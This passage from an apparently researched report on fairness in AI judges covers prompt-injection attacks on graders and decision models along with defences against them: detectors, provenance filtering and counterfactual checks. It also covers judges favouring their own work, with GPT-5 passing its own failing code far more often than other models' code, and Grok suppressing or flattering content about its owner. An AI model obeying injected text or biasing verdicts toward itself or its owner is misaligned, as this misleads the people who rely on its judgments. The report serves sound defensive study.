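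Warnings helped in the student-grading test and changed marks for honest answers by less than 1% of the scale, but attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time on most of the models. The warning's position seemed to matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning placed before the student's answer reduced attention to the injected text by 55%, while two placed after the answer reduced it by 28% and 32%. The earlier warning tells the model how to treat the answer before it starts reading it.

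No single defence has been enough so far. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which attacks got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time and panels of different models did better.

### Normalising documents and extracting facts

A PDF can contain text that never appears on the page, and the characters that software extracts from it can differ from the ones a person sees. Normalising a document converts it to a form in which the human and the model read the same words. One way is to turn each page into an image and run text recognition on it. The operator can then compare the result with the text stored in the file. The literature review in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It.* (2025) describes PhantomLint, a tool that looks for such mismatches and passes any hidden content to a prompt detector.

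Text recognition makes mistakes, particularly in formulas and tables, which could lower an honest author's marks. Some hidden text is also legitimate, such as image descriptions for blind readers. Normalising cannot remove a visible instruction, and it adds little when students type their answers into a plain text box.

Another approach is to keep the model that reads the submission from deciding the outcome. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LexGuard, a system that does this for criminal cases. Two model-based agents, one for the prosecution and one for the defence, list the facts under headings such as conduct, intent and harm, and link each fact to the passage that supports it. LexGuard stores the statutes separately as logical conditions. A solver, a conventional program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then works out which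 offence applies. A plea for sympathy matches none of the conditions, so it should not affect the outcome.

Chen and colleagues report that LexGuard was less vulnerable to manipulative framing. They changed irrelevant details to see whether the verdict stayed the same, and changed material facts to see whether the verdict changed. The second test is necessary because a judge that convicted everyone would pass the first.

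The agents still have to read the hostile text, and they can miss a fact or accept a false claim. A link to a passage shows where a claim appears but not whether it is true. The method also works better for statutes than for essays, because a list of facts can't capture how well a student argues.

### Provenance-based defence

Provenance, the record of who supplied each piece of information, matters because a false claim contains no instruction for a detector to find. False claims do not always change a judge's decision. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a test in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. But *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) showed that comments can overturn decisions without adding any factual claim.

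Researchers tested Jev, a commercial decision model, and five other models. Each case began with a record, followed by comments labelled as from outsiders. A comment that adds no facts and does not change the question cannot change the correct answer, so if it overturns a correct decision, it has caused an error.

The simulated attacker could add up to ten short comments to a case and query the model up to 100 times, seeing its probabilities each time. The comments overturned 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (34.7%) and between 47% and 67% of the other models' correct decisions. Another language model independently confirmed that 65 of the 75 successes on Jev added no facts and broke no other rule of the test. Jev was most vulnerable on questions that required an overall judgment of a long story. The most effective comments argued for a different reading of the question's standard, so explicit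 thresholds in the question should reduce the risk. A student who submits once and sees only a final mark would probably have less success than this attacker.

Wang and colleagues propose a defence, the Provenance Gate, that filters comments by source rather than by whether they seem good or bad. The operator first decides which sources have authority to change the facts of a case. The model then decides from the record and the authorised entries alone, and the gate uses that decision. If the model reaches a different decision with the outsiders' comments included, the gate reports the difference but does not act on it.

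Suppose a model's first decision is to keep a shop's listing online. An authorised inspector then reports that the goods are counterfeit, while the shop's friends post comments defending it. With all of this included, the model's decision stays the same because the friends' comments cancel out the inspector's finding. A simpler check that looked only for changed decisions would miss this. The Provenance Gate queries the model without the friends' comments, gets the decision to remove the listing, and removes it.

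The same query checks whether an authorised entry has changed the rule instead of the facts. If the decision has changed and the model does not clearly answer no, the case goes to a person. A case also goes to a person if the model's answer falls exactly on the boundary between two outcomes. When there are no authorised entries, the original decision stands and the gate needs no extra query.

Wang and colleagues compared the gate with defences that leave the comments in the model's input or try to filter them. They first replayed the 75 successful attacks on Jev, then let the attacker adapt to each defence on a smaller set of cases.

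| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Fall in successes when the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that comments are unverified | 55% | 30% |
| Markers around the comments | 57% | 30% |
| Marks throughout the comments | 49% | 24% |
| Repeating the task after the comments | 41% | 38% |
| Sending low-confidence decisions to a person | 64% | 38% |
| Discarding comments that seem to change the rule | 65% | 62% |
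| Provenance Gate | 100% | Not tested |

The researchers did not run the adaptive test on the gate because they had a proof that the wording of outsiders' text cannot change the final decision. That text never enters the input that produces the decision. The proof assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input and that every source label is correct. If an attacker inserts unlabelled text into the record, the gate treats it as trusted. The gate also does not make the model more accurate. Even without any comments, Jev got 80 of the 300 original cases wrong.

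In a separate test with 18 constructed records, the gate accepted every authorised change of fact with Jev as the judge. With the smallest model as the judge, the gate wrongly stopped 45.5% of them because that model often misclassified a new fact as a new rule.

The gate's larger limitation for contested outcomes is that it protects a decision only from text the judge can do without. A grader cannot mark an essay without reading it. In arbitration, interested parties write the pleadings on both sides, and an operator who excluded them all would leave the judge no dispute to decide. The gate suits content moderation better, because the model can assess a post without the complaints and replies around it. Even there, an outsider who points out a real mistake needs an authorised reviewer to take it up, and whoever authorises reviewers gains influence over the verdict.

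### Detectors and false positives

When the judge has to read the submission, an operator can screen it first. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested PIGuard, a model built to detect prompt injection. It caught 94% of handwritten attacks and 78% of attacks that contained no explicit command. A second detector, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the handwritten attacks but only 3% of the attacks without a command, so a detector's results on familiar attacks don't reliably predict its results on new ones.

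The share of flagged submissions that are honest depends heavily on how rare cheating is. In a test where about half of the answers contained a handwritten attack, 99.6% of the answers that PIGuard flagged contained one, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. If 100 out of 100,000 exam essays contained an attack, PIGuard would catch about 94 of them and also flag about 380 honest essays, so four out of five flagged students would be innocent. The best detector in RobustJudge wrongly flagged about a third of honest answers.

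*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking each response to a question with a known answer twice, first against the correct answer and then against a deliberately false one. If the correct answer is "Salt Lake City" and the false one is "penguin", an honest, correct response should pass the first marking and fail the second. A response that passes both has probably manipulated the judge.

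With GPT-4o as the judge, ordinary marking accepted 95.8% of the attacks. The second check caught nearly all of them, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 97.8% to 94.7%. The check worked poorly with weaker models such as GPT-3.5-turbo. It also requires an answer key that can be falsified, so it does not carry over to most judgments of quality, such as grading essays.

### Penalties for attempts

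A penalty has to cover failed attempts to manipulate the judge as well as successful ones. Otherwise an author loses nothing by trying, even if nine out of ten attempts fail.

Suppose a paper has a 20% chance of acceptance and a hidden instruction would raise it to 50%. If the only penalty is rejection of that paper, cheating improves the author's odds unless the conference catches at least 60% of attempts. Now suppose the author has a second paper with a 50% chance, and the conference rejects both if it finds the instruction. The author can expect an average of 0.7 acceptances from submitting honestly and 1.0 from cheating undetected, so cheating stops helping once the conference catches 30% of attempts. Rejecting all of an author's papers can therefore make up for a weak detector, but it also punishes co-authors who knew nothing about the instruction.

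Heavier penalties require better proof than a detector's flag. A paper about prompt injection may quote an attack as an example, and a student may discuss one in an essay. Even hidden text does not prove that the author added it, since ICML added its own hidden text to every submission. To show who added the text, a conference needs to keep the file exactly as the author uploaded it and a record of every later change.

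## Conflicts of interest among developers, vendors and operators

Developers, vendors and operators control an AI judge, so any of them with a stake in the verdict can influence it directly, whereas a contestant would have to get past them first. That stake is a conflict of interest even if it never changes a verdict. MLB dismissed the umpire Pat Hoberg on this basis, although investigators found no corrupted call.

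### Models that judge their own work

Developers often use language models to mark the work of other language models, and sometimes the judge marks its own answers or those of a closely related model. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that a judge's preference for its own answers was linked to its ability to recognise them, according to Pombal, Rei and Martins's *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

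When a developer's model scores its own answers above other models' answers, the developer can argue that they really are better. Raw scores cannot settle this because an unbiased judge will also score itself higher when the other models' answers are worse (*Play Favorites*, 2025). Researchers need a separate measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a trusted reference score for the same answer. On one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) found that models' bias toward their own answers ranged from -38% to +90% relative to other judges, so some models underrate themselves.

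Pombal and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks that a computer can check. In one experiment, 12 models wrote programs for 177 coding problems and then judged whether each program passed a series of tests. The researchers took only the tests that a program had failed and counted how often the judge said it had passed. They then calculated:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

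A judge with no self-preference has a ratio of 1, meaning it passes its own failures as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, so if it passed 1% of unrelated models' failures, it would pass about 20% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so an operator who chose a judge by accuracy alone would have picked the one with the strongest self-preference.

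Good programmers may make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to spot. To test this explanation, the researchers grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges got them wrong. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, so difficulty explains only part of the effect. On a simpler task, checking whether answers followed instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, but the margin of error was too wide to establish a bias.

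The effect was smaller but still important on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its usual leniency would explain, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The reference was a majority vote of five models, which may share some of the judges' errors. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on image descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to one of its own descriptions that contained errors, while GPT-4o showed relatively little bias.

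Among the open models that Pombal and colleagues tested in several formats, self-preference was worst when the judge chose between two answers and lower when it checked one answer against a list of criteria. This creates a dilemma for operators, because in the RobustJudge tests planted text worked less well when the judge compared answers.

Self-preference could also affect contests in which no developer takes part. A job applicant who knows which model screens applications could ask the same model to write the application. Using a judge of a different brand from the model that wrote the application gives only partial protection. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which judges favoured models trained on text the judges had generated.

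### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operator decides how often each model appears and which scores to publish, and developers benefit from a high rank.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the operator let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

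Choosing the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. If chance moves each version's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes, which is a small edge but could change the order of closely matched models. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from private testing would be genuine.

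Developers also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The leaderboard's organisers disputed the study's accuracy. They argued that every developer could submit more models, so one that tested more often was not treating the others unfairly. They also saw no point in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. These arguments answer the complaint about access better than the complaint about selection, because if every developer published only its best result, all the scores would be too high and the developers able to run the most tests would gain the most.

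Singh and colleagues also had a stake, since several worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. They disclosed this in the paper. They mainly recommended publishing every score permanently, including those of private versions, and also proposed a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time. Another option is to discard the private votes and rate the released model only on new ones. This would remove the advantage of a lucky score, but the developer would keep what it had learned from the extra data.

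### A betting supplier that monitors integrity

The Swiss company Sportradar sells data, odds and betting infrastructure to about 800 gambling operators, according to Sports and Crime Briefing. It also sells integrity services to more than 400 sports bodies, including FIFA and the NBA. Sportradar therefore earns money from gambling operators while advising sports bodies on whether betting on matches looks suspicious.

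Sportradar's defence is that nobody can monitor betting without betting data. In SBC News (2023), it said it tracked 30 billion odds changes a year from more than 600 betting operators. A monitor with no commercial ties to bookmakers would have to buy that information or get a regulator to demand it. Hoberg's case partly supports this argument because it began with a tip from a betting company.

Critics object that companies like Sportradar help create the risk they are paid to detect. Play the Game (2023) reported that data companies make lower-tier matches available to bookmakers, often without the players' knowledge. Francesco Baranca, who chaired Ukrainian football's ethics committee, likened the arrangement to making a cigarette producer "the chief of an oncology surveillance system". Play the Game also reported that some data companies had inflated the number and importance of their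 alerts to win integrity contracts.

Monitoring companies have incentives to report both more alerts and fewer. Frequent alerts suggest that a sport needs a monitor, while few alerts reassure leagues and bookmakers that their product is clean. A change in the number of alerts is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying data. Sportradar acknowledges in *Integrity In Action 2025* (2026) that it does not monitor every sport in the same way and that its figures come mostly from its own data, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rise reflects more match-fixing or closer monitoring.

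In 2026 Callisto Research and the short seller Muddy Waters Capital published reports alleging that Sportradar also served illegal gambling operators. Short sellers profit when a company's share price falls. Sportradar denied the allegations and pointed to that motive, according to *Market News*. The motive is a reason to check the allegations independently, but it does not make them false. Blockport's *Sportradar Rejects Claims It Serves Unlicensed Bettors* quotes the company as saying that it does not "knowingly provide services" to unlicensed operators. The company says it checks licences and can suspend customers who break the law.

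Sportradar could move its integrity work into a separate body with its own board and budget, and supply it with betting data under a fixed contract. Its staff's pay should not depend on betting sales or the number of alerts. Sports organisations might have to pay more for the service if betting revenue currently subsidises it. They could also give a sample of the raw data to a second analyst, who would look for suspicious matches without knowing which ones Sportradar had flagged.

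### Payment for refusals in Medicare

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. On 1 January 2026 it began WISeR, a pilot in six states in which private companies review requests for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine. The government invited the companies to use AI for the reviews, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026).

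A doctor can ask a WISeR company for approval in advance, or treat the patient and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays it. In both cases, the contractors that process Medicare claims have to follow the company's decision, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a ruling by Congress's audit office. When those contractors review claims themselves, Medicare pays them for the cost of the work, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending that their refusals avoid. GAO ruled that Medicare should have submitted the WISeR plan to Congress first, partly because the companies' technology and pay could affect which claims they approve. GAO did not find that either had affected approvals.

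CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains how it calculates the payment in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. For a request refused in advance, it starts with the average regional cost of the treatment, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's performance.

CMS says several safeguards discourage improper refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits the decisions. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, but the company receives at most one payment per patient for each treatment, so needless refusals create unpaid work. The company also loses its payment if the patient wins an appeal.

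That last safeguard is weaker than it may seem. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands and nothing for an approval, and 10% of its wrong refusals are later reversed. Each wrong refusal still earns it an average of $90, before the cost of handling disputes. Wrong refusals would stop being profitable only if the company also lost $900 for each reversal. CMS can cut a company's payments for inaccuracy or end its contract, and these penalties might remove the profit if CMS's audits catch enough of the errors.

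CMS found problems within weeks. Hanson describes letters it sent to four of the six contractors, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the deadline was three. CMS told the Washington contractor that it had "denial patterns that raise questions" about compliance with the programme's guidance. The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog, while Arizona's blamed technical problems and a short start-up period. Delays on this scale look more like poor preparation than a plan to refuse more care, but the letters do not show whether the payment scheme influenced decisions.

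*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) states that the foundation's records contain reports of patient harm. The headline of Terzo's *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (2026) cites 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials alone does not show how many were wrong.

A study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA examined the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives these changes in the use of services:

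| Services | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | -7% | +14% |
| Other services under WISeR | -22% | -4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but never included | -2% | +5% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, which suggests that the reviews caused the larger falls in use of the services they covered. The effect faded between the first and second quarters. The study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they missed, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*. The study also does not isolate the effect of the payment scheme, because reviewers on a flat fee might also have reduced the use of these services.

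In July 2026 the Senate voted 46-50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A month earlier, a House committee had approved a bill that would ban funding for WISeR, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that kept the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, and Congress could use the next one to stop the pilot.

### Platforms as parties

A platform that removes a fraudulent advertisement loses the revenue from it. In November 2025 Reuters reported that, according to internal documents, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, banned advertisers only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher rates to those it only suspected. According to one document, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions that cost more than 0.15% of company revenue. Meta said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 0.15% was not a hard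 limit.

A 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent one active (0.95/0.05). That could be a fair judgment, since a ban can ruin a small business. But Meta chose the threshold and kept the revenue, while the people defrauded by the ads had no say.

An owner's stake can also be personal. Users of Elon Musk's social network, X, often ask Grok, a chatbot from his company xAI, whether a post is true. Its answers usually have no formal force, but they can influence which side of an argument people believe. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users discovered the change because xAI let them see Grok's standing instructions.

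In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated Grok into praising him. But according to The Daily Beast, many of the prompts were open-ended. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts.

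There is no public proof that Musk asked for the praise. The cause could have been an instruction, the model's training or users' prompts. Outsiders can look for favouritism by asking the same questions about Musk and other people, then repeating them with the names swapped. Finding the cause would require xAI's records of the instructions and any changes to the model. Deleting the posts limits the spread of false claims, but it also destroys evidence unless xAI keeps copies.

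### What human arbitrators must disclose

Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an arbitrator's award for "evident partiality". In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), an arbitrator had earned about $12,000 over several years as a consultant to one of the parties. Nobody accused him of actual bias, but the Supreme Court set the award aside because he had not disclosed the relationship to the other side.

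Lower courts disagree about how strong the evidence must be. Some ask whether the undisclosed facts create a reasonable impression of partiality. Others ask whether a reasonable person would have to conclude that the arbitrator was partial, which is harder to prove. If an AI vendor failed to disclose that one party was a regular customer, the award would be more vulnerable under the first test.

The closest precedent for an AI vendor may be *Monster Energy v. City Beverages* (2019). The arbitrator co-owned JAMS, the company that administered the case and had administered 97 arbitrations for Monster in the previous five years. He had disclosed a general interest in the company's success but not his ownership stake, and a federal appeals court set aside the award. Applied to AI, this reasoning would focus on the vendor's finances, because a model has no shares or income of its own.

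Courts have been stricter about judges whose pay depends on their verdicts. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received certain fees only when he convicted. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Court let private insurers appoint the officers who heard some Medicare disputes, partly because the insurers paid claims with federal money and had no financial stake in the result. WISeR companies do have a financial stake, but these cases do not settle whether the scheme is lawful, because *Tumey* concerned a criminal trial and WISeR refusals can be appealed.

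An AI vendor held to similar standards would have to tell the parties, before the case began:

- who trained the model, and whether that developer has a stake in the outcome
- what business the vendor, the developer and their main investors have done with each party
- how the vendor earns its fee, and whether any of it depends on the verdict
- who can change the model, its instructions or its thresholds during the case
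- how the model performed in tests for favouritism towards its own work or particular kinds of party

Vendors may object that some of the information they are asked to disclose is confidential. They may also not know some of it, such as whether a model learned from text that another model wrote. Disclosure is most useful to people who can reject the judge. Two companies choosing an arbitrator can do that, but a Medicare patient or a student taking a state test usually cannot.

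### Recusal, flat fees and independent tests

A human judge with a conflict of interest can recuse themselves. The operator of an AI judge can instead use a model from another developer, but this can create a new unfairness when several developers compete. Suppose models A, B and C judge one another, and their answers are equally good. A gives every answer 60, while B and C give every answer 70. If no model judges itself, A's answers average 70, while B's and C's each get one 60 and one 70, an average of 65. A wins by five points because its answers are the only ones not marked by A, the harshest judge. The operator can correct this by adjusting for each judge's average severity, if the judges have marked enough of the same work to measure it.

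Flat fees remove the direct reward for a particular verdict. CMS could pay WISeR reviewers a fixed amount per case, although this would give them a reason to rush. It could also reimburse their review costs, as it does with the ordinary contractors. CMS could test whether the payment scheme changes decisions by trying flat fees in some areas and keeping the current scheme in similar ones. Flat fees do not stop a vendor from favouring a customer who can send it hundreds more cases.

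Independent testing can reveal bias whatever its cause, but the tester must not depend on the vendor for future work. For WISeR, salaried clinicians could review a random sample of cases without seeing the company's decisions. If 5% of refusals were wrong, a sample of about 1,800 refusals would be enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. The sample should also include approvals, because checking only refusals will miss wrong approvals and may push companies to approve everything.

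## Fixing the model and rules in advance and proving they were used

An operator with a stake in a verdict can choose the winner without falsifying any evidence if it can change the model, the prompt, the marking scheme or the pass mark after learning who stands to gain. The defence is to fix all of these before anyone knows whom they will favour, and then let outsiders check that the operator used them.

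### What a late choice is worth

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how much someone can change a study's findings by choosing the model and prompt afterwards. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A suitable choice of model and wording could produce a statistically significant difference in 94.4% of cases where none existed. It could also reverse a real difference in 68.3% of cases, and either analysis would look almost exactly like an honest one.

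Single verdicts can change too, not just conclusions that rest on many labels. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The models' usual verdicts agreed on 76% of the questions, so an operator free to switch models could have picked the winner on the other 24%. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts would change less often in easy cases, but contested cases are often close.

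An operator can also rerun the same judge until it gives the verdict they want. On average, 13.6% of Yagubyan's trials went against the judge's usual verdict, perhaps partly because the order of the answers varied. If a judge gives the less likely verdict 13.6% of the time, an operator who secretly runs it ten times has a 77% chance (1 − 0.864¹⁰) of getting that verdict at least once. The rules therefore have to fix the number of runs as well as the model.

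### Acceptance testing

Acceptance testing does for a language-model judge roughly what calibration does for a camera. The Judge Reliability Harness, a free tool from the research organisation RAND, automates much of this testing. It uses a language model to rewrite texts with known scores (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026, *Judge Reliability Harness*). Some rewrites should change the verdict, such as an answer altered to clearly break the rule. Others should not, such as a paraphrase, a longer version or one with extra blank lines. The tool also submits identical copies to check whether the score stays the same, and a person can reject bad rewrites before the test begins.

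The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the average share of items on which the four judges returned the expected score. The essays had marks from 1 to 6, while the other two sets mainly needed a yes or no.

| Change to the text | Student essays | Harmful content (HarmBench) | Security misuse (FORTRESS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only (three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
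| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Identical copies | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | Not tested | 63% | 50% |

No judge was reliable on everything. On the security questions, the judges caught only half of the reversed answers, no better than chance. The essay figures make the judges look less reliable than they were, because a mark one point off counted as a failure. On identical copies, marks were off by an average of 0.4 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Llama, by far the cheapest, tended to be the most reliable.

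Most of these tests used only ten items per judge. A score of four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%, so an operator should use the same design with a much larger sample. If a judge makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate is probably below 1%. Someone other than the vendor should hold the test items, and the operator should set the pass mark before seeing any results.

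A judge that compares two answers should also be tested with their order reversed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that reversing the order changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in their study.

### Freezing and hashing the whole judge

Al Masoud and colleagues define a judge as a model combined with its instructions, criteria and worked examples, and treat the processing of its output as part of the same system. A freeze therefore has to cover:

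- the model's weights, the numbers that training produced
- the prompt, marking scheme and examples
- the randomness setting and the number of runs
- any websites or tools the model may consult
- the code that turns the model's answer into a verdict, including the pass mark

The last item is easy to overlook. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two models debated which of two answers was better. When the code could not read a model's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers had not saved the models' full responses, so they could not tell how many verdicts came from the models and how many from this rule.

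To prove later that nothing has changed, the operator can publish a cryptographic hash of all these files. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and a sound hash function makes it impractical to construct two files with the same hash. The operator has to publish the hash somewhere the operator cannot edit, or send it to every contestant.

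In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes that before trading opens, a betting contract's creator record the exact model version and prompt on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Traders who disliked the judge could stay away. But an operator that rents a model from a vendor usually has only a version name to record. It can't hash weights it can't access, and the vendor could change them without changing the name.

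### Commit and reveal for a secret rubric

A hash can also fix a marking rubric that has to stay secret until the exam is over. For example, an exam board might divide 15 marks into 4 for argument, 6 for evidence, 3 for counterarguments and 2 for style.

1. Before the exam, the board attaches a long random string to the rubric and publishes the hash of the two together.
2. Students write their essays, and the AI judge marks them.
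3. The board publishes the rubric and the random string. Anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

Suppose Ana and Ben do equally well on argument and counterarguments. Ana earns full marks for evidence and half marks for style, while Ben does the reverse. On those two criteria, Ana gets 6 + 1 = 7 and Ben gets 3 + 2 = 5. If the board wanted Ben to win, it could swap the two weights, giving Ana 2 + 3 = 5 and Ben 1 + 6 = 7, but the hash of the swapped rubric would not match the hash the board published.

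The random string prevents guessing. Without it, a student who knew the rubric's wording could hash all 364 ways to divide 15 marks among four criteria, with at least one mark each, and see which one matched.

The board could still cheat by publishing hashes of several rubrics and revealing only the convenient one, or by refusing to reveal any. The exam rules should therefore allow only one hash per exam and set a consequence for failing to reveal the matching rubric, such as a complete re-mark by someone else.

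### Logs and re-runs

A matching hash shows that the rubric existed before the exam, but not that the judge used it. The operator needs a record of each decision to show that. In a tamper-evident log, every entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. An operator that held the only copy of the log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so it has to send the latest hash to outsiders regularly. *Delta-1 Settlement Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, would seal the record of an AI decision before an authorised person signs it off.

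Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the model's raw answers, a note of whether the code could read them, and every intermediate vote. However, an operator can run the judge ten times and log only the tenth run, and the log will still look complete. One remedy is to derive the judge's random numbers from a seed that the contestant helps to choose, so that rerunning the judge should give the same answer.

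An independent party can use the frozen files and the log to run the judge again, but the second answer may differ even when nobody has cheated. One cause is deliberate randomness, which an operator can turn off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word. Another is rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

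Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order varies. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, or pieces of text, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

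*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these small differences barely affected tokens the model was almost certain to choose or reject, but significantly affected those with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A re-run is therefore most likely to disagree on the borderline verdicts that people dispute. A mismatch does not prove tampering, and an operator who has tampered can blame rounding.

Operators can remove the variation, but this slows the system. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoRun* that such methods can cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%. Their own method, which keeps the batch size constant, handled 15% to 324% more requests than those methods. It guarantees the same answer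 only on the same hardware and software, which an outside checker may not have. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) obtained identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips for one major part of the calculation.

Checkers can also allow for the noise. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give the checker the same random seed as the operator and measure how far each token departs from what the checker's copy of the model would have chosen. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. After about 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a heavily compressed version of a model from the original almost perfectly. It would therefore expose an operator that used a cheaper judge all season, but it gives much weaker evidence about a single mark, which may be only one token long.

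Where exact repetition is impossible, the rules can define the verdict as the majority of a fixed number of runs. In Yagubyan's experiment, it took 11 runs on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

### Re-runs in a working market

The company Gensyn runs a prediction market called Delphi, where the creator of each market chooses an AI model to settle it. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* divides these models into two kinds. Hosted models from companies such as OpenAI and Google can look up the facts themselves, but nobody can repeat their work exactly. "Verifiable" models run in Gensyn's own software and produce a receipt containing the model, the full prompt and a hash of the computation. Anyone can repeat the run and compare hashes, but the market's creator has to find the facts and paste them into the prompt.

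A verifiable model gives a market's creator an opportunity to cheat by entering false data. In Gensyn's example, a market asks whether oil will exceed $120, and the creator enters the actual price of $107. If the creator entered $127 instead, the model would answer "yes" and every re-run would confirm that answer. AAP's press release *Gensyn Launches Delphi, the AI-Powered Information Market* claims that AI settlement removes "the risk of human manipulation or bias". Gensyn's *Introducing REE*, which describes the software, is more accurate when it says "A receipt is not a lie detector", since a receipt does not show whether the data entered was true.

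### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

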